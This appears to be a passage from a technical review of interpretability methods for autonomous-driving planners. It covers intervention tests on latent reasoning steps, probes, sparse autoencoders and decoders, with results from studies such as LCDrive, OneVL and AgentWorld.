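Another way to keep the reasoning in text is to train on better explanations. People or language models usually write these explanations after seeing what the driver did, so the reasons are guesses. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes both the path and the reasons from rule-based planners, whose calculations can be recorded.

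The researchers ran three such planners in simulation, including PDM-Closed, and chose the one that drove best in each type of situation. One sets its acceleration from the gap to the car ahead, the closing speed and a desired safe distance. In the cut-in, its record would contain the twelve-metre gap and the 10 km/h difference in speed. They converted each record into text with four parts: the scene, the rule or constraint that applied, the options the planner considered, and its decision. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write this text and the path.

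With three cameras, adding detailed reasons cut ADE over three seconds from 0.47 m to 0.26 m. The share of paths that missed the target by more than a set limit fell from 8.30% to 6.40%. Shorter reasons lowered ADE almost as much, to 0.28 m. Each target was the rule-based planner's own path, so the results show that the model imitated that planner more closely, not that it drove better than one trained on human driving.

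Gao and colleagues argue that this method links reasoning to motion by construction. That is true of the training examples, because the recorded calculations produced the recorded path, but the trained model could learn to write the correct reasons while working out the path from the images, as other planners seem to do. Better labels remove one source of false explanations, but a builder would still have to test whether the model uses its own text by changing the stated gap from twelve metres to forty and seeing whether the car brakes later.

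## Testing whether latent steps affect the plan

A builder can test whether a latent step affects the plan by replacing its whole vector and recomputing the path, since the step has no readable words or numbers to edit. Researchers have tried this on language models and on models that answer questions about images, and they often found little effect. Almost no one has tested latent driving planners this way, and the evidence that LCDrive uses its proposals is weaker than its developers suggest.

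### When latent steps count as reasoning

We would be justified in calling a latent step "reasoning" if it passed three tests. First, the step must vary with the scene, so its vectors should differ depending on whether a silver car drifts right or stays in its lane. Second, it must contain information about the future, such as where the silver car will be in three seconds. Third, changing the step must change the plan in the way the step's content predicts. If the builder replaces a forecast that the silver car will cut in with a forecast that it will stay in its lane, the planner should brake less.

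A planner can pass some of these tests and fail others. OneVL's latent steps could decode into an accurate picture of the road one second ahead even if the planner used only the camera image to choose its path. ORION braked when researchers filled its written trace with one repeated word, so a path can depend on an intermediate step without depending on its meaning. Tang and colleagues similarly distinguish grounding, whether a step describes the scene correctly, from action-faithfulness, whether the plan relies on that step.

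Latent steps might also improve driving even if their vectors hold no forecast, because each added position gives the network more computation on the same images. Researchers imitate this effect with pause tokens, placeholders that are the same for every input.

The steps may instead be successive drafts of a path, each slightly better than the last. Tang and colleagues warn that if such refinement raises scores but nobody can inspect it or link it to lower risk, it is hard to certify as reasoning rather than "opaque optimization". Such a planner might still drive well, but an engineer who decoded the positions of other cars from its steps could be reading information that had no influence on the path.

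Most of the evidence for latent steps comes from ablations, in which developers train another version of the planner without them. *Think Densely, Act Sparsely* reports that LECDrive scores 1.08 PDMS lower without its task-specific latent tokens, and Luo and colleagues also compare separately trained versions of LaST-VLA. Such comparisons don't show that the finished planner uses the steps, because training with them may mainly have improved its image features, as it seems to have done in FutureX.

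### Five changes to a trained planner

As in the tests on written traces, the builder keeps everything else fixed and changes only the latent steps.

| Change to the latent steps | If the path stays the same | If the path changes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace them with noise | The planner probably doesn't need their content | It may use the content, or the noise may have disrupted the network |
| Replace them with the same filler in every scene | The steps don't need to vary with the scene | It may need scene-specific steps, or the filler may be unlike anything in training |
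| Insert steps from another scene | The planner may ignore the steps, or both scenes may call for the same path | It probably uses the content, especially if the path moves towards the other scene's |
| Remove the later steps | It doesn't need the more distant forecasts | It may use them, or it may cope badly with a shorter sequence |
| Supply correct steps | It may ignore even good steps, or its own may already be good | It can use good steps, but it may not produce them |

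A builder can reduce these ambiguities with a few controls. Putting the planner's own steps back through the editing procedure should leave the path unchanged. Many planners also sample their paths at random, so the builder should compare runs that use the same random seed, as Manalu and colleagues did with written traces. They also subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. The equivalent for a traffic forecast would be a change to a road user irrelevant to the plan, such as a car parked far behind.

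The replacement also has to cover all the latent values that the path tokens can attend to. The model computes new values at each latent position in every layer, partly from the image. If the builder replaces only the vector that enters the first layer, later layers may recover the lost information from the image. OneVL feeds in the same latent tokens for every scene, so replacing those tokens would test nothing, and the builder would have to change the hidden states instead. Leaving out the latent positions avoids this problem, but it also removes the computation done there.

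### Little effect in image question-answering

In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) ran replacement tests on four models that answer questions about images. Each model generates latent steps, typically 6 to 12, before it answers in text. Its developers trained these steps to match encodings of a helper image, usually a crop of the relevant part of the picture.

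On two benchmarks of spatial reasoning and fine visual detail, each model's accuracy stayed within two percentage points of normal under at least one replacement. The researchers then used VisCoT, a dataset whose helper images let them supply correct steps too. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Its own steps | Unrelated crop | Noise | Zeros | No steps | Correct steps |
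|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 62 | 64 | 61 | 59 | 60 | 63 |
| LVR | 73 | 73 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 77 |
| LanteRn, after reinforcement learning | 83 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 83 |
| Monet, before reinforcement learning | 76 | 75 | 71 | 41 | 78 | 77 |
| Monet, after reinforcement learning | 83 | 81 | 82 | 85 | 83 | 86 |

Testing only one replacement can mislead. Setting Monet's steps to zero cut accuracy from 76% to 41% (first Monet row), but the model scored 78% with no steps at all. The zeros must therefore have disrupted the model instead of depriving it of useful information.

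Viveiros and colleagues blame the training data. A crop contains only what is already in the full image, so a model has little reason to learn to use the crop's encoding. To test this explanation, they retrained LanteRn with pause tokens in place of latent steps. It scored 79%, the same as a version that received correct steps. They then masked the relevant part of each input image during training and testing, so that only the latent steps could supply it. This model scored 75% with correct steps and 59% with noise in their place, so it had learned to use the latent steps.

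A more realistic test used puzzles about rotating shapes, where the helper image showed the rotation. Choosing among four answers, the model was right 86% of the time with correct latent steps and 25% to 30% of the time with replacements. With steps it generated itself, it scored only 33%, because it had learned to rely on its latent steps but not to produce good ones.

A driving planner has a similar shortcut, because it can produce its path tokens by using the image, not the latent steps, to work out where the silver car is heading. LaST-VLA blocks this shortcut only in its first training phase, so a builder should test whether the finished planner uses the latent steps.

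Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, also tested whether latent steps vary with the input. They ran Monet and LVR on 100 questions from five benchmarks, and a third model, Mirage, on route-finding puzzles. Latent steps at the same position were nearly the same across images and questions, and became more alike as the sequence went on. Text and image tokens varied much more.

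When Li and colleagues replaced all of Monet's latent steps with one identical vector, accuracy rose by 0.5% on one benchmark and fell by 1.0% and 0.7% on two others. For Mirage, they replaced the steps with noise that had the same mean and spread, so that it would be less likely to disrupt the model, and again found almost no effect. They also wrote 30 new questions about image regions that Monet's steps should have described. Given only the latent steps, Monet did worse than models that guessed from the question text.

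High similarity between vectors is weak evidence of failure, because vectors can share a large common part and still differ in small ways that matter. In the rotation puzzles, the correct steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction, yet they raised accuracy to 86%. A better check is whether each step resembles its own target more than other targets. Viveiros and colleagues ranked 300 correct encodings by their similarity to each generated one. The matching encoding was among the top ten in at most 10% of cases, compared with 3.3% by chance.

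These findings may not carry over fully to driving, because the models answer questions about still images and do not have to forecast traffic. Short-answer accuracy is also a coarse measure, whereas a planned path can reveal an effect of a few centimetres.

### Transplanted steps in language models

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) attribute a larger role to latent steps in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They studied language models trained with Coconut and CODI, mostly on mathematics problems. In one experiment, they inserted the whole latent sequence from one problem into another to see whether the answer would move towards the donor problem's answer.

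| Change | Answers that changed | Change in the target answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent steps | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Turn one early step towards an answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Adjust one early step to favour the correct answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Insert latent steps from another problem | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Insert written steps from another problem | 95.0% | −4.51 |

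The latent transplants had a directional score of 48.3%, compared with 30.0% for written steps. Chang and colleagues conclude that latent sequences carry a plan that biases the model towards the donor's answer. Any such bias is slight, because the transplants changed only one answer in forty. If the directional score is the share of transplants that made the donor's answer more likely, 48.3% is also close to chance.

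Removing the latent steps changed about four times as many answers as replacing them with steps from a different problem. One would expect this if the steps mainly provided extra computation, although removing them may also have disrupted the model.

The edits to a single early step had a clearer effect, and the stronger edit made the correct answer about 2.8 times as likely. However, the researchers found that edit by calculating which change to the vector would favour the correct answer. A similar calculation can find small changes to an image that alter a model's answer. The result shows that changing the vector can change the answer, but not that the vector normally contains the information used to reach it.

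The effect of latent steps may also depend on the task. Viveiros and colleagues describe another language-model study in which researchers could shorten or remove latent sequences without harming performance on logic problems, but the sequences seemed to matter more in mathematics. A builder therefore can't assume that a result from one task will hold for driving.

### LCDrive's proposals

For LCDrive, Tan and colleagues instead measured how far the final path lies from the model's two proposals, without changing either proposal. They analysed a version that receives true agent states, and averaged the distances over the first five seconds.

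| Distance | Before reinforcement learning (m) | After reinforcement learning (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two proposals | 0.412 | 0.353 |
| From the final path to the nearer proposal | 0.614 | 0.581 |
| From the proposals to the human's path | 0.976 | 0.961 |
| From the final path to the human's path | 0.784 | 0.749 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that LCDrive actively uses its proposals, because the final path lies close to one of them. They add that it selects and refines the more promising proposal, because the final path is closer to the human driver's than the proposals are.

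The distance between the proposals makes this less convincing. After reinforcement learning, the final path lies on average 0.581 m from the nearer proposal, although the two proposals are on average only 0.353 m apart. The distance to the nearer proposal would be zero if the planner had copied one of them, and about 0.18 m if it had averaged them.

The final path would be somewhat close to the proposals even if the planner ignored them, because both come from the same images and past motion. In the cold start, LCDrive also learned its proposals from a frozen planner and its final path from the human driver. The frozen planner and the driver would do much the same thing on most roads, so the outputs learned from them would be similar.

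Tan and colleagues point out that the final path is closer to a proposal (0.581 m) than the proposals are to the human's path (0.961 m). But the first distance is to the nearer of two proposals, while the second is the average for both. The human's path also reflects choices that nobody could predict from the images, so two outputs of the same model will usually be closer to each other than to the human's path.

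Another possible explanation for the final path's lower error is that LCDrive, in this version, can also use true world-model tokens for the next five seconds, whereas the frozen planner that supplied the proposals received only the past second of traffic. LCDrive could use these tokens to improve its path and ignore the proposals. The drop from 0.614 m to 0.581 m after reinforcement learning is ambiguous too, because the reward pulled the final path towards the human's and the proposals also moved slightly closer to it.

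Tan and colleagues could test whether the final path depends on the rollouts by running the planner several times on each clip and comparing the final path from one run with the proposals from another. If the distance stays near 0.58 m, the shared scene explains the closeness. If it is clearly larger, the planner must be using its rollouts, because random sampling makes the rollouts differ between runs and nothing else connects a final path to the proposals from its own run. Tan and colleagues already sample six paths per clip for their main results, so the test would take little extra work.

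There is better evidence that LCDrive can use its world-model tokens. True tokens improve its path in the oracle tests, and they contain facts about the future that the images don't. But a token that the planner predicts contains only what it has worked out from its inputs, and it can use those inputs directly to choose a path. Tan and colleagues describe LCDrive as robust to errors in its predicted tokens, but a planner that made little use of them would also be robust to those errors.

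### A test for the cut-in

No published study seems to have replaced the latent steps of a trained driving planner with different content to see how its path changes. Tang and colleagues list intervention tests among the work still needed on latent rollouts. The nearest result is from Xiaomi, whose planner had fewer close encounters when its extra latent steps were switched on and its weights were unchanged. Switching the steps off removes their computation as well as their content, so the comparison doesn't show whether the planner benefited from a forecast in those steps or just from the extra computation.

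LCDrive would suit a fuller test because its encoder turns labelled boxes into world-model tokens. A builder could edit a silver car's recorded positions so that it stays in its lane, then run the encoder to create new tokens without decoding anything. These tokens would also describe a plausible scene, which Tang and colleagues require for a valid test because an implausible step may change the plan just by disrupting the model.

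The builder could run the test on the nearly 1,200 cut-in clips in LCDrive's validation set, with the version of the model that predicts its own tokens. The reference path would come from tokens encoded from the unedited boxes, so that any difference between the paths comes from the edit, not the encoder. The table shows the result expected under each of four hypotheses when the builder changes the latent steps but not the images.

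| Change | The path follows the forecasts | The path refines the proposals | The steps only add computation | The path ignores the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the forecasts, the silver car stays in its lane | Brakes less | No change | No change | No change |
| In the forecasts, the silver car brakes hard after moving over | Brakes more | No change | No change | No change |
| One proposal speeds up, and its forecasts show a collision | Does not speed up | Speeds up | No change | No change |
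| All steps come from an empty road | Brakes less | Brakes less | No change | No change |
| No latent steps | Gets worse | Gets worse | Gets worse | No change |

A real planner might combine these behaviours, so the size of each change matters. After four seconds, a car that holds 50 km/h is more than nine metres ahead of one that slows to 40 km/h. If the edited forecast moves the four-second waypoint by only 30 cm, the forecast has little influence on the plan.

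For a fairer scale, the builder could erase the silver car from the video and rerun the planner. Manalu and colleagues did this for objects named in written traces, choosing an editing tool that also removes shadows and reflections because these could reveal the missing object. The builder could also use the edited video to test whether the latent steps vary with the scene. If they do, erasing the silver car should change the predicted tokens more than erasing a parked car far behind.

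An unchanged path would be hard to interpret if the images plainly showed the silver car crossing the lane line, because a good planner might rely on the images over a forecast that contradicts them. The builder should therefore include moments just before the drift becomes obvious, when the car could plausibly either stay in its lane or cross the line.

A planner that passes this test will also follow its forecasts when they are wrong, as Alpamayo 1.5 did with false text describing a clear road. The builder would have to measure separately how accurate the forecasts are, and test in closed-loop simulation whether the planner recovers from a bad one.

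## Reading the latent steps: decoders, probes and readable formats

An intervention test can show that a planner's path depends on its latent steps without showing what those steps contain. To find that out, a builder has to translate the vectors into something a person can check, such as positions, sentences or pictures.

Most of LCDrive's tokens are readable, because anyone with the table of action codes can add up the movements and draw the proposed path. Its 20 forecast tokens have no decoder, so Tan and colleagues illustrate its reasoning with true agent states instead of the forecasts. For each scene, they show only the rollout whose actions most resemble the final path. An engineer who mistook these pictures for typical logs would overestimate how accurate the forecasts are and how closely the proposals match the final path.

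A person can recover more from some other planners. For example, AgentWorld, the planner in *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving*, has one token per road user.

| Planner | What a person can recover | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| LCDrive | Proposed movements, but no traffic forecasts | A table of codes |
| LaST-VLA | Approximate features of a video model and a 3D model | The adapters from training, then further decoding |
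| OneVL | A written explanation and two future camera frames | Two decoders with 4 billion parameters each |
| AgentWorld | The type, box and future path of each nearby road user | A small network from training |
| FutureSightDrive | A predicted camera frame | Nothing further |

### OneVL's decoders also receive the camera image

After a drive, a developer can explain a plan by running the two decoders that were used to train OneVL. One generates the camera view half a second and one second ahead, and the other generates a few sentences that end with a decision. In one example on the *OneVL* project page, the stated reason is that the right side of the lane is close to an undrivable area, and the decision is to "maintain speed and turn left".

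*Xiaomi OneVL* compares the decoded text with reference explanations for 500 NAVSIM scenes. The decoded decision matched the reference in 71.0% of scenes, compared with 67.2% for SIM-CoT and 73.2% for the planner that writes out its reasoning, which is only 11 scenes more than OneVL. According to the *OneVL* model card, the decoder recovers 97% of the quality of written reasoning, which agrees with the average of this measure and two others.

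For NAVSIM, a model wrote the reference explanations by turning object and lane labels into sentences. A high score therefore shows that the decoder describes scenes much as that model did, but not that the description fits OneVL's path, because the comparison doesn't include the path.

A more serious problem is that the language decoder, like the image decoder, receives the encoded camera image along with the latent steps. It is a large vision-language model, so it could work out much of the explanation from the image. If OneVL's latent steps contained no information about the silver car, the decoder could still find the car in the image and write that the planner should yield, which would hide the error the engineer was looking for.

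Neither decoder directly receives the navigation command or the car's speed, so this information can reach them only through the latent steps. A decoded "turn left" therefore probably does depend on the steps. But the command is one of the planner's inputs, so the steps could copy it without any reasoning.

### Checking a decoder against its own guesses

A builder can measure how much a decoder gets from the latent steps by training a second decoder on the same images and explanations, but with latent steps from another clip chosen at random. If the first decoder matches the reference decision in 71% of scenes and the second in 69%, the steps add two points to what the image provides. *Xiaomi OneVL* reports no such control. A stricter version would give the second decoder the image, the command and the past motion, but no latent steps. Any advantage the first decoder still had would have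 to come from something the planner computed, although the planner might only have processed the image better than the decoder could.

Recorded drives provide another check, at least for forecasts. In the cut-in, the builder could locate the silver car in the decoded frame and in the real frame from one second later, then measure the distance between the two positions. Overall similarity between the frames would be a poor measure because most of the road hardly changes in a second. The natural baseline is the image decoder before the developers connected it to the planner, when it had only the current image.

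Neither check shows whether the planner uses what the decoder recovers. To find out, the builder has to change the latent steps, as in an intervention test, and then check both the path and the decoded output.

| After a change to the latent steps | The path changes | The path stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The decoded output changes | The decoder may be reading content that the planner uses | The decoder is reading content that the planner ignores |
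| The decoded output stays the same | The planner uses something the decoder misses | The change was too small, or neither depends on that part |

Even in the top-left cell, the path and the decoded text could depend on different parts of the same vector. The evidence is stronger if the path changes as the new text implies, for example if the planner brakes less when "yield" becomes "the lane is clear".

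### Probes that receive only the vectors

A probe is a small model that predicts one property, such as the distance to the car ahead, from a stored vector. The simplest kind is linear:

predicted distance = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the vector, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A probe receives no camera image, so it can't find the silver car on its own, but it can still learn accidental patterns. Frames from one drive look alike, so a probe trained and tested on the same drive could score well by recognising the street. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) avoided this in *Driving the Wrong Way*, where they predicted a planner's speed, acceleration and navigation command from its internal features and tested their probes on entire drives left out of training.

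LCDrive would be easy to probe. A builder could run its encoder on labelled boxes from any number of recorded scenes and train a small network to recover the boxes from the resulting tokens. The network's error on these tokens would show how much detail the encoder loses when it compresses 64 road users into two vectors. Any extra error on the tokens LCDrive generates itself would come mainly from bad forecasts.

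But LCDrive learns its forecasts by minimising squared distance to the target vector. If the silver car is equally likely to cut in or stay in its lane, the best prediction under that loss is the average of the two vectors. A probe trained only on true tokens would never have received such an average, and it might place the car on the lane line or fail to detect it. An engineer could mistake a car placed on the line for a confident forecast that it will straddle two lanes.

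### Splitting a vector into features

A probe finds only what the builder thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder can turn up properties that nobody listed in advance. It rewrites each vector as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary:

*z* = the *k* largest values of *Ex*, with any negative ones set to zero

*x̂* = *Dz*

Here *x* is the planner's vector, and training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* to bring the reconstruction *x̂* close to *x*. Each position in *z* is a feature. Because only *k* features can be active at once, many of them each come to represent one recognisable thing, such as a stopped car ahead. People name the features by looking at the scenes that activate them most.

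*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a small planner with one front camera. The planner has no latent reasoning steps, but it has a single vector of 384 numbers that is convenient to inspect. The vector initially encodes the car's past motion and route command. Four layers add information from the image, and the planner then uses the vector to generate 50 candidate paths. A scorer estimates each path's error and picks the path with the lowest estimate.

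The researchers grouped features that tend to be active together, without using any labels. The groups matched the route command in 98.3% of scenes, but this is partly expected because the command is an input to that same vector. A better test varied the image, command and past motion separately. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%, so about two thirds of the variation did not depend on the image.

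When Gagvani and colleagues edited an image to turn a green light red, a few features changed sharply and the planned path went from driving on to stopping. To test whether such features affect braking, they increased one feature at a time and recomputed the path. If a feature becomes more active when a red light, stop sign or pedestrian appears, increasing it by hand should make the planner brake more. The effect on braking was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, where chance would give about 50%. The correlation between a feature's response to these objects and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. This alignment is too weak for an engineer to infer what a feature does from the scenes that activate it, although the researchers call it consistent.

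They also trained a small add-on that uses the features to correct the scorer's estimates. It reduced the error of the selected path by 3.44%, or about 5 cm. The same add-on achieved 80% of that reduction when it used the planner's raw vector instead of the features. A version with an encoder trained from scratch alongside the add-on reduced the error by 2.86%, so the autoencoder contributed less than a centimetre. All these tests were open-loop.

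### A higher score from switching features off

Motzkus and Bernhard tried sparse autoencoders on two larger planners, GTRS and iPad, which also score candidate paths. GTRS has a separate output for each part of its score, such as collisions, progress and traffic lights, so the researchers could trace which features affect which part.

Several features that respond to a car ahead influenced every part of the score, including compliance with traffic lights. The planner probably learned to treat a car ahead as a sign of a traffic light, because drivers often come up close behind another car at an intersection. Such a planner could misjudge a red light on an empty road. The method also showed that removing the rear camera's image left iPad's features unchanged, so the planner was ignoring that camera.

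The researchers then switched off three features in GTRS that seemed to harm several parts of the score. EPDMS, the extended NAVSIM score, rose from 49.6 to 59.3, compared with 52.4 for the original planner without an autoencoder. The subscore for staying on the road rose from 74.6 to 87.5, but progress fell from 63.8 to 53.8. The planner had become more cautious, and a lower weight on progress might have had a similar effect.

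The autoencoder's own errors can also account for part of such a gain. One version reconstructed the planner's vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.990, but inserting it lowered EPDMS to 41.8. A larger version, at 0.996, raised it to 55.2 with no feature switched off. Because small reconstruction errors can change the driving score as much as a deliberate edit, a builder should compare every edit with both the unedited autoencoder and the original planner.

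### Tracing a missing object through the planner

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) instead altered the input, removing 3,062 objects one at a time from 210 nuScenes images and measuring how far Alpamayo 1's planned path moved. On average, removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 m, a traffic light by 0.48 m and a car by 0.35 m. Removing a red light moved it about three times as far as removing a green one.

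These averages look sensible, but the results for individual objects were unstable. When the researchers ranked the objects in each scene by influence and repeated the test with other random seeds, an object's rank varied by 4.7 places on average. With about 15 objects per scene, random rankings would vary by seven or more places. The researchers had also blanked every camera except the front one and replaced the video with a single still image, so the planner had much less input than usual.

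Panda and colleagues then measured how much each removal changed the last token before the part of the planner that generates the path. In 16.9% of cases, this token changed less than the median while the accuracy of the path changed more than the median. If the two were unrelated, 25% of cases would fall into this group, so the token carries some relevant information. But it can't carry all of it, and an engineer who reads only this token may miss what changed the path. Random variation in the sampled paths could also account for some of the 16.9%.

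They also tried the logit lens, which needs no training because it uses a language model's own output layer to turn a hidden state into words. Removing an object changed the probability of its name by only about 0.00001, and the word "bus" sometimes became more likely after the bus was removed. Any information the planner stores about a bus does not seem to be in a form close to the word.

### Formats that people can read from the start

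Developers can avoid much of this work by choosing a readable intermediate step. FutureSightDrive's predicted frame needs no decoder. It is also easy to edit for an intervention test, in which a developer can erase the silver car from the frame and rerun the planner.

Generating images wastes computation on details that don't matter for driving, such as texture and lighting. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* reports times per plan of 0.36 seconds for FutureSightDrive, 0.40 for VLA-World, which also generates images, and 0.31 for AgentWorld. The same paper reports that removing the camera images only slightly worsened the paths of existing planners that predict frames, so a convincing frame may have little to do with the plan.

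AgentWorld's tokens represent road users. A small network is trained to recover each road user's type, three-dimensional box and future path from its token, and to read unused tokens as "no object". The planner then writes a short rationale that refers to the tokens, for example that agent 3 is crossing its path, followed by an action and waypoints. The small network is kept frozen during reinforcement learning, where it helps compute the reward, and is dropped for driving. It should therefore still be able to decode the finished planner's tokens, and a builder could run it in the car.

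The researchers also tested whether the path depends on these tokens. Reordering the tokens, with each keeping its own road user's state, left the path error at 0.27 m. Attaching the states to the wrong tokens raised the error to 0.63 m and the collision rate from 0.08% to 0.74%. This mismatch test is closer to the one proposed for LCDrive than Xiaomi's on-off comparison is, because the planner still runs the same number of tokens. The result is still inconclusive, because a mismatch may simply disrupt the planner, and the larger error doesn't show whether the path moved in the direction expected from the swapped states.

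Readable steps did not make AgentWorld less accurate. With the same base model, labels and training, the error was 0.27 m with agent tokens, 0.49 m with a summary of the whole scene, and 0.58 m with structured text. These are open-loop results on nuScenes, where planners can score well by using shortcuts, but AgentWorld also did better than AutoVLA in the closed-loop Bench2Drive test, completing 61.4% of routes compared with 57.7%.

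Agent tokens require labelled boxes for training, and they leave out kerbs, lane markings and anything else that isn't a road user. The decoded boxes are only about as good as those of older camera-based detectors, with a mean average precision of 0.318 out of 1. *GeoVLDrive* (2026) restores some of the missing geometry by training its latent steps on future depth, a high-level action and the motion of at most one key road user. A log of these steps would be shorter and easier to read, but it would omit the silver car if the planner picked the wrong car as the key one.

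### Which method for which job

Sparse autoencoders and probes are a good choice for debugging, where speed hardly matters and a wrong lead only wastes time. They can reveal faults that affect thousands of scenes, such as a planner ignoring one of its cameras. An engineer should treat a feature's name as a hypothesis about what it represents, and confirm it by changing the feature or the image.

A run-time check must answer within a fraction of a second and have a known error rate. AgentWorld's small network suits this best. Fixed rules could compare its boxes with those of a separate detector and raise an alarm if a car near the planned path has no token. They could also check the path against each road user's decoded future. Given the quality of the boxes, the builder would first have to measure how often such alarms are false. OneVL's language decoder is a poor choice because it writes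 text one token at a time and could mention a car that the planner had missed.

To let investigators reproduce what the planner computed before a crash, the car should save the raw latent vectors along with the camera images, past motion, random seed and model version. The vectors take little space. If each of LCDrive's 20 forecast vectors held 1,000 numbers of two bytes each, one plan would need 40 kB, and ten plans a second would need 0.4 MB per second. Investigators could then rerun the plan, apply more than one decoder and test each reading by intervention. They should use decoders with error rates measured before the crash, since a decoder trained or adjusted afterwards could produce the account its builders expect.
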